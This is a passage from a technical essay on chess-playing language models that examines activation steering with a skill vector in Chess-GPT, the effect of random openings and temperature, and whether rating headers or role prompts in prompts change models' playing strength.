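Subtracting the skill vector might lower Chess-GPT's estimate of the players' skill, making it predict weaker players' moves. It might instead disrupt something else, such as the model's record of where the pieces are, and cause blunders that even weak players wouldn't make. In either case, the model would play legal moves and lose games.

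The 98% rule excludes only severe failures. A program that picked legal moves at random would pass with 100% but lose nearly every game.

The illegal moves probably directly caused few losses. HaileyStormC, in *Exploring Mamba's Capabilities with Chess*, used a modified version of Karvonen's playing script that counts a game as lost after five illegal attempts. If Karvonen's runs had the same rule, a model with 2% illegal moves would seldom lose that way, although its illegal attempts may cluster in difficult positions. In that case, most of the extra losses must have come from bad legal moves.

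When the vector is subtracted, the search is for the settings with the lowest score, which favours settings that damage the model as long as they pass the legal-move rule. The search for the highest score, used for addition, tends to reject such settings. If one setting only made the model imitate weak players and another also made its internal representation of the board less accurate, the search for the lowest score would select the second.

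The size of the loss is another reason for caution. Under the bell curve assumed in the previous section, players in the lowest sixth have an average rating of about 1,410, which is 280 points below the training average. If the model's strength fell by as much as that of the players it imitates, switching from average players to this group would lower it by about 280 points, but subtracting the vector lowered it by 490. The vector may have pushed the model towards even weaker play than this group's, or some of the loss may come from damage to the model. The comparison is rough because nobody has measured how closely Chess-GPT's strength follows the level it is imitating.

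In Karvonen's experiments, subtracting the vector for a white pawn on c2 removed that pawn from the model's internal board but also made the other white pawns less distinct. Subtracting a skill vector at fifteen layers could also make the internal board less distinct. Running the board probes on the weakened model would show whether it still tracks the position. If their accuracy stayed near 99%, a loss of board information could not explain the poor play.

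A puzzling detail in the appendix also bears on this. Karvonen writes there that contrastive vectors were more successful in all the skill tests, yet the probe-derived vectors lowered the scores further:

| Model | No vector | Contrastive vector subtracted | Probe-derived vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | 69.6% | 11.9% | 7.9% |
| 8 layers | 49.6% | 5.5% | 3.8% |

Subtracting the probe-derived vectors weakened the models more, by about 80 rating points for the larger model and 70 for the smaller. Karvonen may have meant success in some broader sense, or the statement may be wrong for subtraction. As the example with two activations showed, a probe's weights can push a network into states that real games do not produce, so the lower scores could reflect more damage rather than a better imitation of weak players.

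### Controls that would settle it

The most obvious control is to subtract a random vector of the same length at the same layers. If that also lowered playing strength by 490 points, the drop would have nothing to do with skill. Karvonen's paper and blog post report no such test. The published code includes a random control for the board probes, which replaces the true contents of the squares with random labels, but I found no equivalent for the skill vector.

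In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) include this control in a similar experiment on Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine that learns by playing against itself. They found that its network often has the right answer to a chess puzzle in its middle layers, then switches to a safer, wrong move. To test whether a preference for safety causes the switch, they steered the network to give less weight to concepts such as threats from the opponent.

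They chose the steering strength on a random half of 10,000 puzzles, measured the result on the other half, and repeated this for 200 random splits. They tested 50 random vectors the same way, including choosing the best strength. The best safety vector raised the share of solved puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%, well above what the random vectors achieved. At the strength that worked best across all 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 puzzles it had failed without the vector and failed 129 it had solved.

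This gain of 3.8 percentage points is about the same size as Karvonen's gains of 2.7 and 5.2, but the method rules out lucky settings and the general effect of disturbing the network as explanations. The gain was measured on puzzles, where the winning move is often a sacrifice, so it doesn't show that adding the same vector would win more games. The method would be fairly easy to apply to Chess-GPT.

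A random vector is a fairly weak control, however, because it may miss most of what the network uses and so do little harm. In a space of 512 dimensions, a random direction typically has an overlap of only about 0.04 with any given direction, where 1 means identical. A vector for some other real property of the game could do much more harm.

*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* applies this stricter idea to a chess transformer with 270 million parameters, using the absolute pin, in which a piece cannot move because it would expose its own king. A mean-difference intervention along a pin direction changed the model's evaluation of positions, but a placebo direction for a broader concept showed a problem with treating this as evidence about pins in particular. For Chess-GPT, suitable placebos would be the average difference between games with many and few captures,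 or between games with different openings. If subtracting one of these weakened the model as much as subtracting the skill vector does, the drop in playing strength would be little evidence about skill.

The most direct test would be to measure how much probability the model gives to the actual moves of players rated below 1550, with and without the vector subtracted. If subtraction makes the model imitate weak players, it should improve these predictions and worsen those for players rated above 2050. If it only damages the model, both sets of predictions should get worse. Karvonen reports no such comparison, so the results show that subtraction makes Chess-GPT play badly, but not that it makes the model play like a weak human.

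### The estimate of the opponent

The skill vector may also change Chess-GPT's estimate of its opponent's skill. Karvonen sorted the games by White's rating, but opponents are usually close in strength, so the average difference between the groups reflects both players' skill. If Chess-GPT estimates each player's skill separately, adding the vector probably raises both estimates, especially since it acts on the characters of both players' moves.

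Stockfish chooses its own moves, so this cannot make it play better or worse. It could affect Chess-GPT's moves, because people play differently against weak opponents. For example, they may set a crude trap that only a beginner would fall into. This effect is probably small compared with that of the player's own level. But we cannot tell from the win rates whether the vector represents the skill of the player to move or the general level of the game.

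One way to separate the two would be to use games between unequal players. Subtracting the average activation in games where White is 300 points weaker from the average in games where White is 300 points stronger would largely cancel the general level. Another way would be to add the existing vector only at the characters of one player's moves. The published code already has functions that locate White's and Black's moves in the text.

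The two players' skill levels are easier to separate in Maia-2, a model that predicts human moves, because it takes the ratings of the player to move and the opponent as two inputs, and an experimenter can change either one alone. However, *Playing Dumb* (2026), a study of how Maia-2 simulates different skill levels, keeps the two ratings equal throughout, so its experiments also change both players' levels together.

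### Attempts in other architectures

HaileyStormC's project comes closest to a replication. It compares transformers with Mamba, an architecture that processes text by updating a fixed-size memory instead of using attention to look back at earlier characters. HaileyStormC trained 50-million-parameter models of both kinds on Lichess games and tried contrastive activations on the Mamba model.

The contrast was between games the model had won and games it had lost, with separate averages for different stages of the game. It did not use players' ratings. The results were mixed, with slight improvements in some conditions and the best performance at a scale of 0.8. HaileyStormC thinks tuning the scale for each layer and stage of the game could improve the results.

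Unlike Karvonen's vector, a vector of this kind may signal to later layers that the model is ahead without changing their estimate of the players' skill, because the model usually has the better position in games that it goes on to win. This is plausible because HaileyStormC's probes could read both the strength of the position and the balance of material from the Mamba model's activations. HaileyStormC did not probe for the players' ratings. The mixed results are therefore not a failed replication of Karvonen's skill vector, and there seems to be no published test of a rating-based vector in a Mamba chess model.

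## Games that begin with 20 random moves

Steering made a much larger difference in games that began with random moves. A program played 20 random legal moves, and Chess-GPT then continued the game against Stockfish level 0. The 16-layer model's score fell from 69.6% to 16.7%, and adding the skill vector (the average activations in strong players' games minus those in weak players' games) raised it to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that the random moves had lowered the model's estimate of the players' skill, so it predicted weak moves although it was capable of better ones.

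As in the ordinary games, each condition consisted of 5,000 games. The numbers in brackets are again ratings relative to Stockfish level 0:

| Start of the game | Vector | 16 layers | 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 69.6% (+144) | 49.6% (−3) |
| 20 random moves | none | 16.7% (−279) | 15.7% (−292) |
| 20 random moves | added | 43.2% (−48) | 31.3% (−137) |
| 20 random moves | subtracted | 5.9% (−481) | 3.6% (−571) |

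With the vector added, the 16-layer model regained 26.5 of the 52.9 percentage points it had lost, or 50%. The 8-layer model regained 15.6 of 33.9, or 46%. In rating points, both models regained a little over half of what they had lost. These gains are about 30 and 19 standard errors, so a lucky choice of settings cannot explain them, though it might explain the small gain in ordinary games. Vectors derived from the rating probe did almost as well in the larger model (42.2%) but clearly worse in the smaller one (24.7%).

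### How random moves could lead to weak play

Karvonen argues that an accurate predictor should expect more weak moves after a random opening, because good players don't play random moves and the game is probably between weak players. Chess-GPT had no further training that might have taught it to try to win anyway. In *Manipulating Chess-GPT’s World Model*, Karvonen compares the model to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that often answered nonsense questions with more nonsense, since that was a likely continuation of the text. Nick Cammarata got GPT-3 to flag such questions by telling it to answer them with "yo be real".

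The earlier example with strong and weak players shows how far a bad opening can lower the estimate. Suppose one player's first ten moves are random, and three are sound and seven are blunders. The odds that this player is strong fall from even to 1.6³ × 0.4⁷, or about 1 to 150, and it takes 11 sound moves in a row to bring them back. Chess-GPT's own moves also become part of the text it continues, so if a low estimate makes it play badly, its bad moves will keep the estimate low.

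The argument also requires that Chess-GPT's activations represent the random moves as low-skill play. Consistent with this, the rating probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill. But the probe had only two possible outputs, "low" and "high", and neither group of human games used to fit it contained anything like a random opening.

The steering result is evidence that the low skill estimate causes the weak play. Steering with the vector more than doubled the larger model's score without changing the text of the game. If the model had been unable to play these positions at all, pushing its activations towards those from strong players' games should not have helped.

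The gap between the two models also suggests that they play worse after random openings because they are predicting the moves of weak players. In ordinary games the larger model is 147 rating points stronger than the smaller one. After random openings the gap is only 13 points, which could be chance, and with the vector added it is 89. Two models of unequal ability would play at about the same level if both were predicting the moves of the same weak players. If they were losing track of the board instead, the larger model should have kept more of its lead, since it tracks the board more accurately. Subtracting the vector lowered both scores further, so the gap did not close simply because the scores had reached a minimum.

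### Whether random openings even out the results

Twenty random moves can leave one side with a lost position before the real game starts. A reader of Karvonen's results suggested that this might push every player's score towards 50%, in which case 43.2% could be a good result.

This cannot explain the drop, because both models fell far below 50% and the smaller one had started at 49.6%. But it matters for the recovery, because if even a much better player could score only about 50% from such positions, the steered model would have regained most of what it could.

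Karvonen checked by having levels of Stockfish play each other, 5,000 games at a time:

| Pairing | No random moves | 20 random moves | 40 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 against level 0 | 81.2% | 81.2% | 77.9% |
| Level 15 against level 9 | 65.5% | 72.8% | 67.5% |

The margin of error is about one percentage point. Twenty random moves did not bring either score closer to 50%, and even 40 had only a small effect on the first pairing. Karvonen points out that the stronger level always played White, and moving first may be worth more in a chaotic position, which could hide some levelling. Alternating the colours would rule this out. Still, a player moderately stronger than Stockfish level 0 can evidently score far more than 43.2% after a random opening, so levelling probably doesn't explain the half of the loss that was not recovered.

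### Losing track of the board, or choosing badly

Random moves also lead to positions unlike those in the training games, and Chess-GPT might play these badly whatever its estimate of the players. Li and Jiang (2026), in *Tracking vs. Deciding*, distinguish two abilities that a model needs if it receives only a list of moves. It has to reconstruct the board from the moves (tracking, T), and it has to choose a good move on that board (decision quality, Q). They propose that the weaker ability limits performance:

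P ≤ min(T, Q)

According to Karvonen, a random opening lowers Q because the model predicts what weak players would do. Alternatively, the opening may lower T, or it may lower Q simply because the model never learned good moves for such positions.

Li and Jiang also give a rough formula for how soon a game leaves the territory that the training data covers:

t* = log(N/k) / log(b)

Here N is the number of training games, b is the effective number of continuations at each move, and k is the number of similar examples the model needs in order to track the board reliably. With Chess-GPT's 16 million games, k = 1 and three plausible continuations per move, t* is about 15 moves. A random player picks from roughly 30 legal moves, and with b = 30, t* falls to about 5 moves. This shows how quickly random play departs from the training games, although the formula ignores a lot, as Li and Jiang stress,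 and Chess-GPT plays well in human games it has never seen.

Evidence suggests that random moves make the position harder to track. *Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) trained four kinds of network on 10 million Lichess games to output the complete position after every move, including castling rights. An answer counted as correct only if every part was right. On human games, accuracy largely stopped improving once the networks reached about 18 million parameters. On random legal games of the same length, clear differences between the networks remained even at the largest size, about 43 million. A network can therefore score almost perfectly on human games and still make tracking errors on random ones. Karvonen's 99.6% for the board probe was measured on human games, and there is no matching figure for random openings.

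A model much closer to Chess-GPT did fairly well against random moves, however. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained an 86-million-parameter transformer on Karvonen's dataset of 16 million Lichess games and had it play Black against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. The model made an illegal move in 10.7% of the games, compared with 28.7% when White played the moves to which the model gave the highest probability. Random moves by one side clearly did not ruin the model's play, although games against a random opponent may well end sooner, which leaves less time for an illegal move. The amount of training data seems to matter a great deal. The same architecture trained on 500,000 high-quality games made an illegal move in 82.3% of its games against the random opponent.

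A legal move can still be a terrible one, so these figures are weak evidence of how well a model chooses moves. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested this more directly in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They gave a 270-million-parameter transformer the position itself, so it did not have to keep track of the board. They removed from its training data every position that could arise only through pawn promotion, such as one with three white queens, and then tested it on such positions. In positions with extra pieces, it made legal moves 97.2% of the time but picked Stockfish's first choice only 30.5% of the time, compared with 56.3% in ordinary positions.

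That comparison exaggerates the harm, because a side with three queens usually has many winning moves and Stockfish's top move is just one of them. On puzzles, where only one move is good, accuracy fell from 70.5% to 67.7%. Strange positions seem to make a network of this kind play somewhat worse, but not nearly enough to explain a drop like Chess-GPT's. However, this network was larger and learned from Stockfish's moves instead of people's.

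If P equals the smaller of T and Q, a vector that only improved the choice of moves could not have helped a model whose weak point was tracking. The steering result therefore rules out the version of the rival account in which such a vector helped a model limited mainly by tracking, although tracking might have become the limit after steering.

Li and Jiang's own results suggest that the weaker ability is not the only one that matters. They trained models with 28 and 120 million parameters, with and without giving more weight to games by high-rated players. The larger size mainly improved tracking, cutting illegal moves from 1.06% to 0.22%, while the weighting mainly improved decisions. Each change alone helped the small model, whereas just one of them should have helped if the weaker ability alone set the model's strength. The larger model beat the small one by 80 wins to 54, the weighted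 small model beat it by 40 to 23, and a model with both changes beat it by 66 to 8. Perhaps size improves decisions as well. Either way, a random opening could harm both of Chess-GPT's abilities at once, and a vector that repaired one of them would still raise the score.

### The half that did not come back

Karvonen leaves open why the vector recovers only about half of the loss. Chess-GPT may generalize poorly to positions so far from its training data, or it may have more ability that a better intervention would bring out.

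The intervention may be too weak for these games. The vector measures the gap between two groups of ordinary human players, and a game with 20 random moves may lie well outside that range. Adding enough of the vector to turn a typical weak player's game into a typical strong player's might not lift such a game even to the average. Adding more is not an easy fix, because adding too much breaks the model.

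Some of the recovered half may have nothing to do with the estimate of skill. Weak players' games are probably messier than strong players' games, so the vector may partly point from messy positions to orderly ones, and adding it might help Chess-GPT keep track of the board. Running the board probes on these games, with and without the vector, would show whether tracking had worsened and whether adding the vector improved it.

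One could also change the evidence about skill without changing the position. After `1.Nf3 Nf6 2.Ng1 Ng8`, every piece is back on its starting square, but each player has wasted two turns. If Chess-GPT played worse after a few turns of this, and the board probes still gave the right position, an unfamiliar position could not be the reason. In a related test on draws by repetition, Li and Jiang kept the position the same but removed the earlier repetitions from the text. This changed some of their model's decisions to repeat or avoid the position.

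The opposite test would keep the strange position but add evidence of skilled play. After the 20 random moves, a strong engine could play both sides for 15 turns before Chess-GPT took over. If Chess-GPT plays badly mainly because its skill estimate is low, it should then regain much of its strength without an added skill vector.

A chess model could plausibly have hidden ability of this kind, since *Playing Dumb* found that Maia-2 still encoded chess concepts when low skill settings made its moves worse. The experiments show that at least part of Chess-GPT's missing strength was suppressed rather than absent, but they do not show that all of it was.

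### Outplaying the people in the training data

The skill vector changes which moves a model predicts. A model can also become stronger through the way it picks a move from its predictions, which depends on a setting called temperature, written τ. If P(m) is the predicted probability of move m, the model plays it with probability

P(m)^(1/τ) / Σ P(m')^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over all moves. At τ = 1, the model plays each move as often as it predicts it. As τ approaches zero, it always plays the likeliest one.

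Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the good move, 30% make one blunder, and 30% make another. At τ = 1 the model blunders 60% of the time, as the players do. At τ = 0.1 it finds the good move about 90% of the time, and at τ = 0.001 practically always. A low temperature works like a majority vote, which cancels out mistakes that differ from player to player but amplifies mistakes that players share. If 60% of players make the same blunder, the model will make it almost every time at a low temperature.

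In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether this lets a model beat the people it learned from. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters, the size of the larger Chess-GPT, on Lichess games written out character by character. They trained each model only on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The text included the moves and the result, but no ratings. Each model then played 100 games against each of Stockfish levels 1, 3 and 5, whose Lichess ratings Zhang and colleagues had measured as about 1552, 1842 and 2142.

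At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model cannot outperform its best training player at a temperature of 1 in an idealized setting where every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position. In that setting, a perfect predictor performs at the average level of the players, which cannot exceed the level of the best one.

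In an analysis of 100 games by the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. Much of this gain came from a few positions where a blunder would have greatly reduced that chance.

The model capped at 1500 did not surpass the players in its training data. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity: players in this larger group may make more similar choices, so a vote among them corrects fewer mistakes. In positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games, moves were less varied when the cap was higher. This trend covers only three datasets and leaves out most of the middle game, where positions rarely repeat. About 1500 may also be the limit for a model of this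 size after this training, since the other two models stopped there too.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined the conditions more closely with simulated experts who wrote statements about a fictional world. When 100 experts each knew 20% of the facts but made different mistakes, a language model trained on their statements answered more than 80% of questions correctly at low temperature. According to the paper, a model can still do better than any one expert when the experts share the same misconceptions, if they write mostly about the subjects they know best, because the most knowledgeable then have the most influence on each answer.

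With random openings, this second route works in the opposite direction. Good players almost never reach such positions, so the most similar training examples come mostly from weak players. In the sum over skill levels, P(skill | game) gives nearly all the weight to weak players, and the vector shifts some of it back to strong ones. But the model then has to predict how a strong player would handle such a position with few examples to draw on, which may be one reason the vector recovered only half of the lost performance.

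The *Transcendence* results also raise a problem for Karvonen's explanation. At low temperature, a model trained only on players rated 1000 or lower finished about 100 points below Stockfish level 1. After a random opening, the 16-layer Chess-GPT was 279 points below Stockfish level 0, which is a weaker opponent. If Chess-GPT was also playing its most likely moves, predicting the moves of weak players should not have weakened it so much. Karvonen does not give the temperature for these games, and a high one would remove the conflict. The conflict would also disappear if Chess-GPT estimated the players' skill as far below 1000, which 20 random moves might well cause. Otherwise, much of the drop must come from the unfamiliar positions themselves.

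## Stating a rating in the prompt

Adding a skill vector requires access to a model's activations, which users of commercial models rarely have. They can instead state a rating in the prompt, above the moves. In the best-known case, many people got good chess out of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct by using a header that named two grandmasters and included a high rating. This doesn't show that a lower rating would have made the model play worse, and none of the comparisons described below changed the rating alone.

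### What a rating header adds

Chess-GPT has to infer the players' strength because Karvonen's training text left out the headers. A model trained on complete game records also gets the ratings and can learn how players with a given rating move. A user who wants moves at the level of a 1500 player could then start the text like this:

```
[White "???"]
[Black "???"]
[WhiteElo "1500"]
[BlackElo "1500"]
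[TimeControl "300+0"]

1.
```

This form comes from Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, who used it to test several language models.

In the sum over skill levels, a header changes the starting value of P(skill | game). In the earlier example, strong players find a sound move 80% of the time and weak players 50%. Suppose a header gives a strong player's rating and such headers are right 95% of the time, since players have bad days and ratings go out of date. The odds that the player is strong then start at 19 to 1 instead of even. With the header, the chance that the player is strong is 88% after one blunder, compared with 29% without it. With the header, the chance is 33% after four blunders in a row, and 11% after the ten random moves of the previous section, which were three sound moves and seven blunders. An ideal predictor would therefore keep predicting strong play after a few bad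 moves, but not after a random opening.

Training only weakly pushes a model to use the header, because the moves reveal much of the same information. In the example, a predictor given each player's group has a total loss about 2.0 lower over 40 moves than one that always predicts 65%. But its loss is at most ln 2, or 0.69, lower than that of a predictor that infers the group from the moves, however long the game is. In general, the limit is the entropy of the header, the amount of information it contains. With 16 equally common rating bands, the limit is ln 16, or 2.8, per game.

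The network that Siu and Istead trained had a loss of about 1.5 per move in its development runs, or 105 for a game of 70 individual moves. A header could therefore reduce the total loss by less than 3%, and by even less in practice, because even a whole game reveals a rating only roughly. A language model that also has to learn openings, rules and ordinary English could easily fail to learn to use the header.

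### Grandmaster headers for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct

OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a text-completion model, in September 2023. Within days, users found that it could play chess by continuing a game written in PGN. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, connected it to Lichess using a header that named Garry Kasparov as White, rated 2900, and Magnus Carlsen as Black, rated 2800. Carlini wrote that the ratings didn't matter much, but ran no comparison to show this.

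*Debunking the Chessboard* (Acher, 2023) compared two prompt headers for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. The original described a world championship game between Carlsen, rated 2885, and Ian Nepomniachtchi, rated 2812. The altered one described a tournament game in Rennes between made-up players, "MVL, Magnus", rated 2737, and "Ivanchuk, Ian", rated 2612. The model played at temperature 0 against Stockfish at several levels between about 1300 and 2000 Elo, and games containing an illegal move counted as losses. It performed at 1742 with the original header and 1752 with the altered one, and Acher concluded that there is no magic header.

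That conclusion is fair for the two headers, within limits. Only 99 games used the altered header, and about 240 used the original at the same temperature. By the standard error formula used earlier, the 10-point difference has a margin of nearly 90 points either way. More importantly, both headers describe elite players. Even if the model plays much the same under 2885 and 2737, which would be reasonable, it could play quite differently under a header of 1200.

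Acher's experiment gives a user who wants a weaker opponent better evidence for changing the temperature than for changing the header. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.8 lowered the model's rating from 1742 to 1519.

Other header lines may also affect the model's output. Both of Acher's headers gave the result as "1-0", a win for White. In 49 of the 439 games against Stockfish, the model wrote "1-0" instead of a move, and it was playing Black in all but one of these. Acher suggests that it may have been resigning, and White was winning in 44 of the 48 such games that Acher checked. But the "1-0" in the header may also have led the model to write it. Running the same games with "0-1" in the header would show how much the result line contributed.

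Siu and Istead tried headers that differ much more in rating. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct positions from human games and measured its move-matching accuracy, the share of positions where it chose the same move as the human player. One header named the players as Carlsen and Kasparov, rated 2900 and 2800. The other gave the actual players' ratings and the time control, with question marks in place of names.

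| Games | Carlsen and Kasparov header | Players' ratings and time control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichess, players rated 900–1100 | 43.44% | 44.57% | +1.13 |
| Lichess, mixed ratings | 52.18% | 53.12% | +0.94 |
| Lichess, rapid games | 52.48% | 53.70% | +1.22 |
| Over-the-board tournaments | 55.25% | 55.14% | −0.11 |

The rapid test has 127,852 positions, so its gain of 1.22 percentage points is about six standard errors, too large to be chance. The gains on Lichess games are still 0.8 to 1.0 points when the first ten individual moves of each game are left out, so they don't come only from better guesses at the opening.

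The rows show the pattern we would expect if the model used the ratings. A grandmaster header is badly wrong for ordinary Lichess players and less wrong for tournament players. Siu and Istead also added 500 points to every rating in the tournament set to bring the ratings closer to the Lichess scale, which would have made the two headers more alike.

Still, three things changed at once, so removing two famous names or adding the time control could account for some or all of the gain. Move matching is also only indirect evidence about strength, because a model can predict people's moves better without playing worse.

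The missing experiment would keep the names, result and time control fixed, set both ratings to 1000, 1500, 2000 or 2500, and play the model with each header against the same Stockfish level. About 400 games per header would be enough to detect a difference of 50 rating points.

### When the header and the moves disagree

In one example from Carlini's post, the moves conflicted with the header, which gave ratings of 2900 and 2800. White opened with the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which the king moves forward on the second move. A strong player trying to win would respond by developing normally, but GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct moved its own king forward, which is one of the worst replies.

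Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, two of the best players in the world, once played exactly these moves against each other, so copying the joke may be a good prediction even for players rated 2900. The moves may therefore only appear to have outweighed the header. An ordinary blunder, such as leaving a knight where a pawn can take it, would be a better test because there is no tradition of playing it as a joke.

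Carlini also ran a larger test that kept the position the same and changed only the move history. The model had to solve puzzles from real Lichess games. For each puzzle, a program constructed a second sequence of legal moves that reached the same position through absurd play, such as giving away a queen while promoting a pawn to a knight. The model did only half as well with the absurd history.

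This is close to the test proposed above for Chess-GPT, since the final board is no more unusual than before. Carlini offers the same two explanations as for Karvonen's random openings: the model estimated that the players were weak, or it lost track of the board. We can't tell from the score alone which is right. Carlini doesn't say which header these games used. If it was the usual one, stating a rating of 2900 did not prevent the loss.

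Acher's experiments include another conflict, in 73 games that began with ten random moves before the model played Stockfish. The model made an illegal move in only two of these games, so it usually tracked the board well enough to continue. Acher did not calculate a rating from them because the random moves often gave one side a large advantage. Comparing a high and a low rating header after the same random openings would avoid this problem, since the starting advantage would be the same for both.

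### Role prompts for chat models

A chat model receives instructions instead of a document to complete, so users often give it a role. Acher told GPT-4 that it was a professional, top international grandmaster playing a serious game in PGN. It scored 4.5 points in 94 games against Stockfish, a rating of about 1305 with illegal moves counted as losses, so the role evidently did not make it play at grandmaster level. Almost a third of the games contained an illegal move. Acher hardly varied the role, so we don't know whether "grandmaster" raised the result or whether "beginner" would have lowered it.

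OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) reports that the chess games in GPT-4's pretraining data came only from players rated 1800 or higher. Such a filter should help a model play well, but it also removes examples of how a player rated 1000 moves. The model would then have seen few game records that match a header rating of 1000, though it might know from articles and forum posts that beginners hang pieces. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the same filter applied to GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct.

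Prompts affect whether a general model can use the chess ability it has. The post *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* contrasts popular videos of ChatGPT making absurd illegal moves with its much better play when users prompt it correctly. Acher likewise found that instructions beginning "You play a chess game" worked less well for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct than a PGN header. But these differences come from the prompt's format. A header can bring out a model's best chess just by making the text look like a game record, whatever rating follows "WhiteElo".

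Benchmarks of newer general models mostly measure how well they can play. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues rank more than 50 models by their games against an opponent that moves at random, and estimate an Elo rating for some of them against a chess engine. These ratings would be the natural baseline for testing role prompts. If a model plays at 1300 without instructions, playing at 2000 requires ability it may not have, while playing at 900 requires it to hold back in a believable way. These requests could easily have different outcomes, so a test that only asks for stronger play would reveal little about how well prompts control playing strength.

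### ChessGPT had headers in its training data

In *ChessGPT*, Feng, Luo and colleagues (2023) trained a language model of the same name, with about 3 billion parameters, on chess games and text about chess. (It is unrelated to Karvonen's Chess-GPT.) They deliberately kept the game headers, noting that the Elo ratings in them carry information about the players' strength.

The games also cover a wide range of ratings. 17.5 million are from Lichess, mostly by players rated 1000 to 2000; 440,000 are by professionals rated 2000 to 2800; and 3 million are between chess engines rated 2800 to 3700. ChessGPT therefore had the data it needed to learn how a stated rating relates to the quality of the moves.

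Yet when Feng and colleagues varied the Elo rating in the prompt, the scores for ChessGPT's moves barely changed. So training a model on games with headers isn't enough to make it play at the rating stated in the prompt.

The small saving in loss calculated above is one possible reason. Another is that "WhiteElo" can hold a Lichess rating, a professional's rating or an engine's rating, which come from separate pools but appear in the same format. A header of 2800 could belong to a very strong Lichess player, a world champion or a program. The model could often tell which from the names and other header lines, but the number alone would be a poorer guide to skill than if every rating came from one pool.

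ChessGPT does use other information in its prompt. In tests by Siu and Istead, the base version matched 80% of human opening moves when the prompt described the opening, compared with 61% when the prompt had only a header with the ratings and time control. Training strongly favors using an opening's name because it narrows the next move to one or two candidates and so greatly reduces the loss, whereas a rating slightly shifts the probabilities of many moves.

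ChessGPT predicts human moves poorly outside the opening. On Lichess blitz games, excluding the first ten individual moves, it matched 43.4% of human moves when the header gave the players' ratings, while GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct matched 55.0% with the same header. ChessGPT often produced illegal moves, which Siu and Istead replaced with random legal ones. A model that often produces illegal moves may have little playing strength for a stated rating to adjust.

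### UniMaia: words that modify a chess network

Siu and Istead's own model, UniMaia, uses two networks. The first is a version of Leela Chess Zero that already plays strong chess. It receives the board directly, and its weights stay frozen. The second, ChessGPT, only turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each piece of text. Siu and Istead adapted ChessGPT slightly during training.

Between them sits a trainable branch with a copy of each layer of the chess network. At layer n, the frozen layer B and its copy C receive the same input:

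h_n = B_n(h_{n−1} + r_{n−1})

r_n = Z_n(C_n(h_{n−1} + r_{n−1}, e))

Here h is the output of the frozen layer, e is the encoded prompt, and r is a correction that the next layer receives together with h. The copy uses attention to combine the prompt with its information about the board. Z is a layer whose weights start at zero, so when training begins every correction is zero and UniMaia plays exactly like the original network. A similar branch at the end corrects the score of each move.

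UniMaia's correction resembles steering with a skill vector, but Karvonen's vector is the same for every position, and a person chooses its scale. UniMaia computes a new correction for each position and prompt, and training on human games determines its size.

The corrections are small in the first 14 of the network's 15 layers, and much larger in the last layer and in the final step that scores the moves. Siu and Istead also compared UniMaia's activations with the unmodified network's on 256 positions. The activations were more similar in games between higher-rated players, and the correlation between similarity and rating was about 0.4. This makes sense if predicting weaker players' moves requires a larger departure from a network built to play well.

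Siu and Istead trained UniMaia on 67 million positions from Lichess games played between 2013 and 2022, choosing games so that all rating levels and time controls were well represented. They used GPT-4 Turbo to write 2,208 prompt templates and filled them with each game's ratings, opening and other details. UniMaia matches 55.5% of moves in the same blitz test, again without the first ten individual moves, compared with 41.3% for the unmodified chess network. Allie, which receives ratings as a trained input instead of as text, reaches 56.4%. Most of UniMaia's gain over the original network probably comes from learning how people play in general, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of the stated rating.

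To test the effect of the rating alone, Siu and Istead took four positions, from an early opening to an endgame, and varied the rating in the prompt from 0 to 3400. The probabilities of the leading moves followed clear overall trends, with smaller fluctuations, especially in openings with many reasonable moves. Neighbouring ratings gave similar probabilities, which was not guaranteed because text models process a number as pieces of text.

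The middlegame prompt called the player "a beginner" at every rating, including the highest. The probabilities still tracked the stated rating, so the word did not cancel the rating's effect. Repeating the test at the same ratings with "master" in place of "beginner" would show whether the word had any effect.

When the stated rating is far below the training range, UniMaia's play gets somewhat stronger again. Lichess did not allow ratings below 600 in the years the training games come from, so the model saw no examples of players rated 200. Siu and Istead think that the frozen network has more influence on play where training data is thin. A user who enters a very low rating to get the weakest possible opponent could therefore get a stronger one than by entering 700.

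Small changes in wording can matter as much as the content. Adding a full stop to "Open with the English Opening" noticeably changed the probabilities. After `1.e4 c5`, "Play the Alapin Sicilian" made c3, the move that defines this opening, the most likely, but "Open with the Alapin Sicilian" made Nf3 the most likely. About a third of the instruction templates begin with "Play", and none begin with "Open". These examples all concern openings, but wording may well affect requests for a rating too, so a fair test of strength would phrase each request in several ways.

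The evidence on UniMaia's strength has two further gaps. Three of the four prompts in the rating test gave both players the same rating, so the two ratings changed together, and the middlegame prompt gave no rating for the opponent. Siu and Istead also tested UniMaia only on single positions, not in games. Its predictions change with the stated rating, but nobody has measured whether it scores like a 1200 player when the prompt states 1200.

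### CHSM8: style without strength

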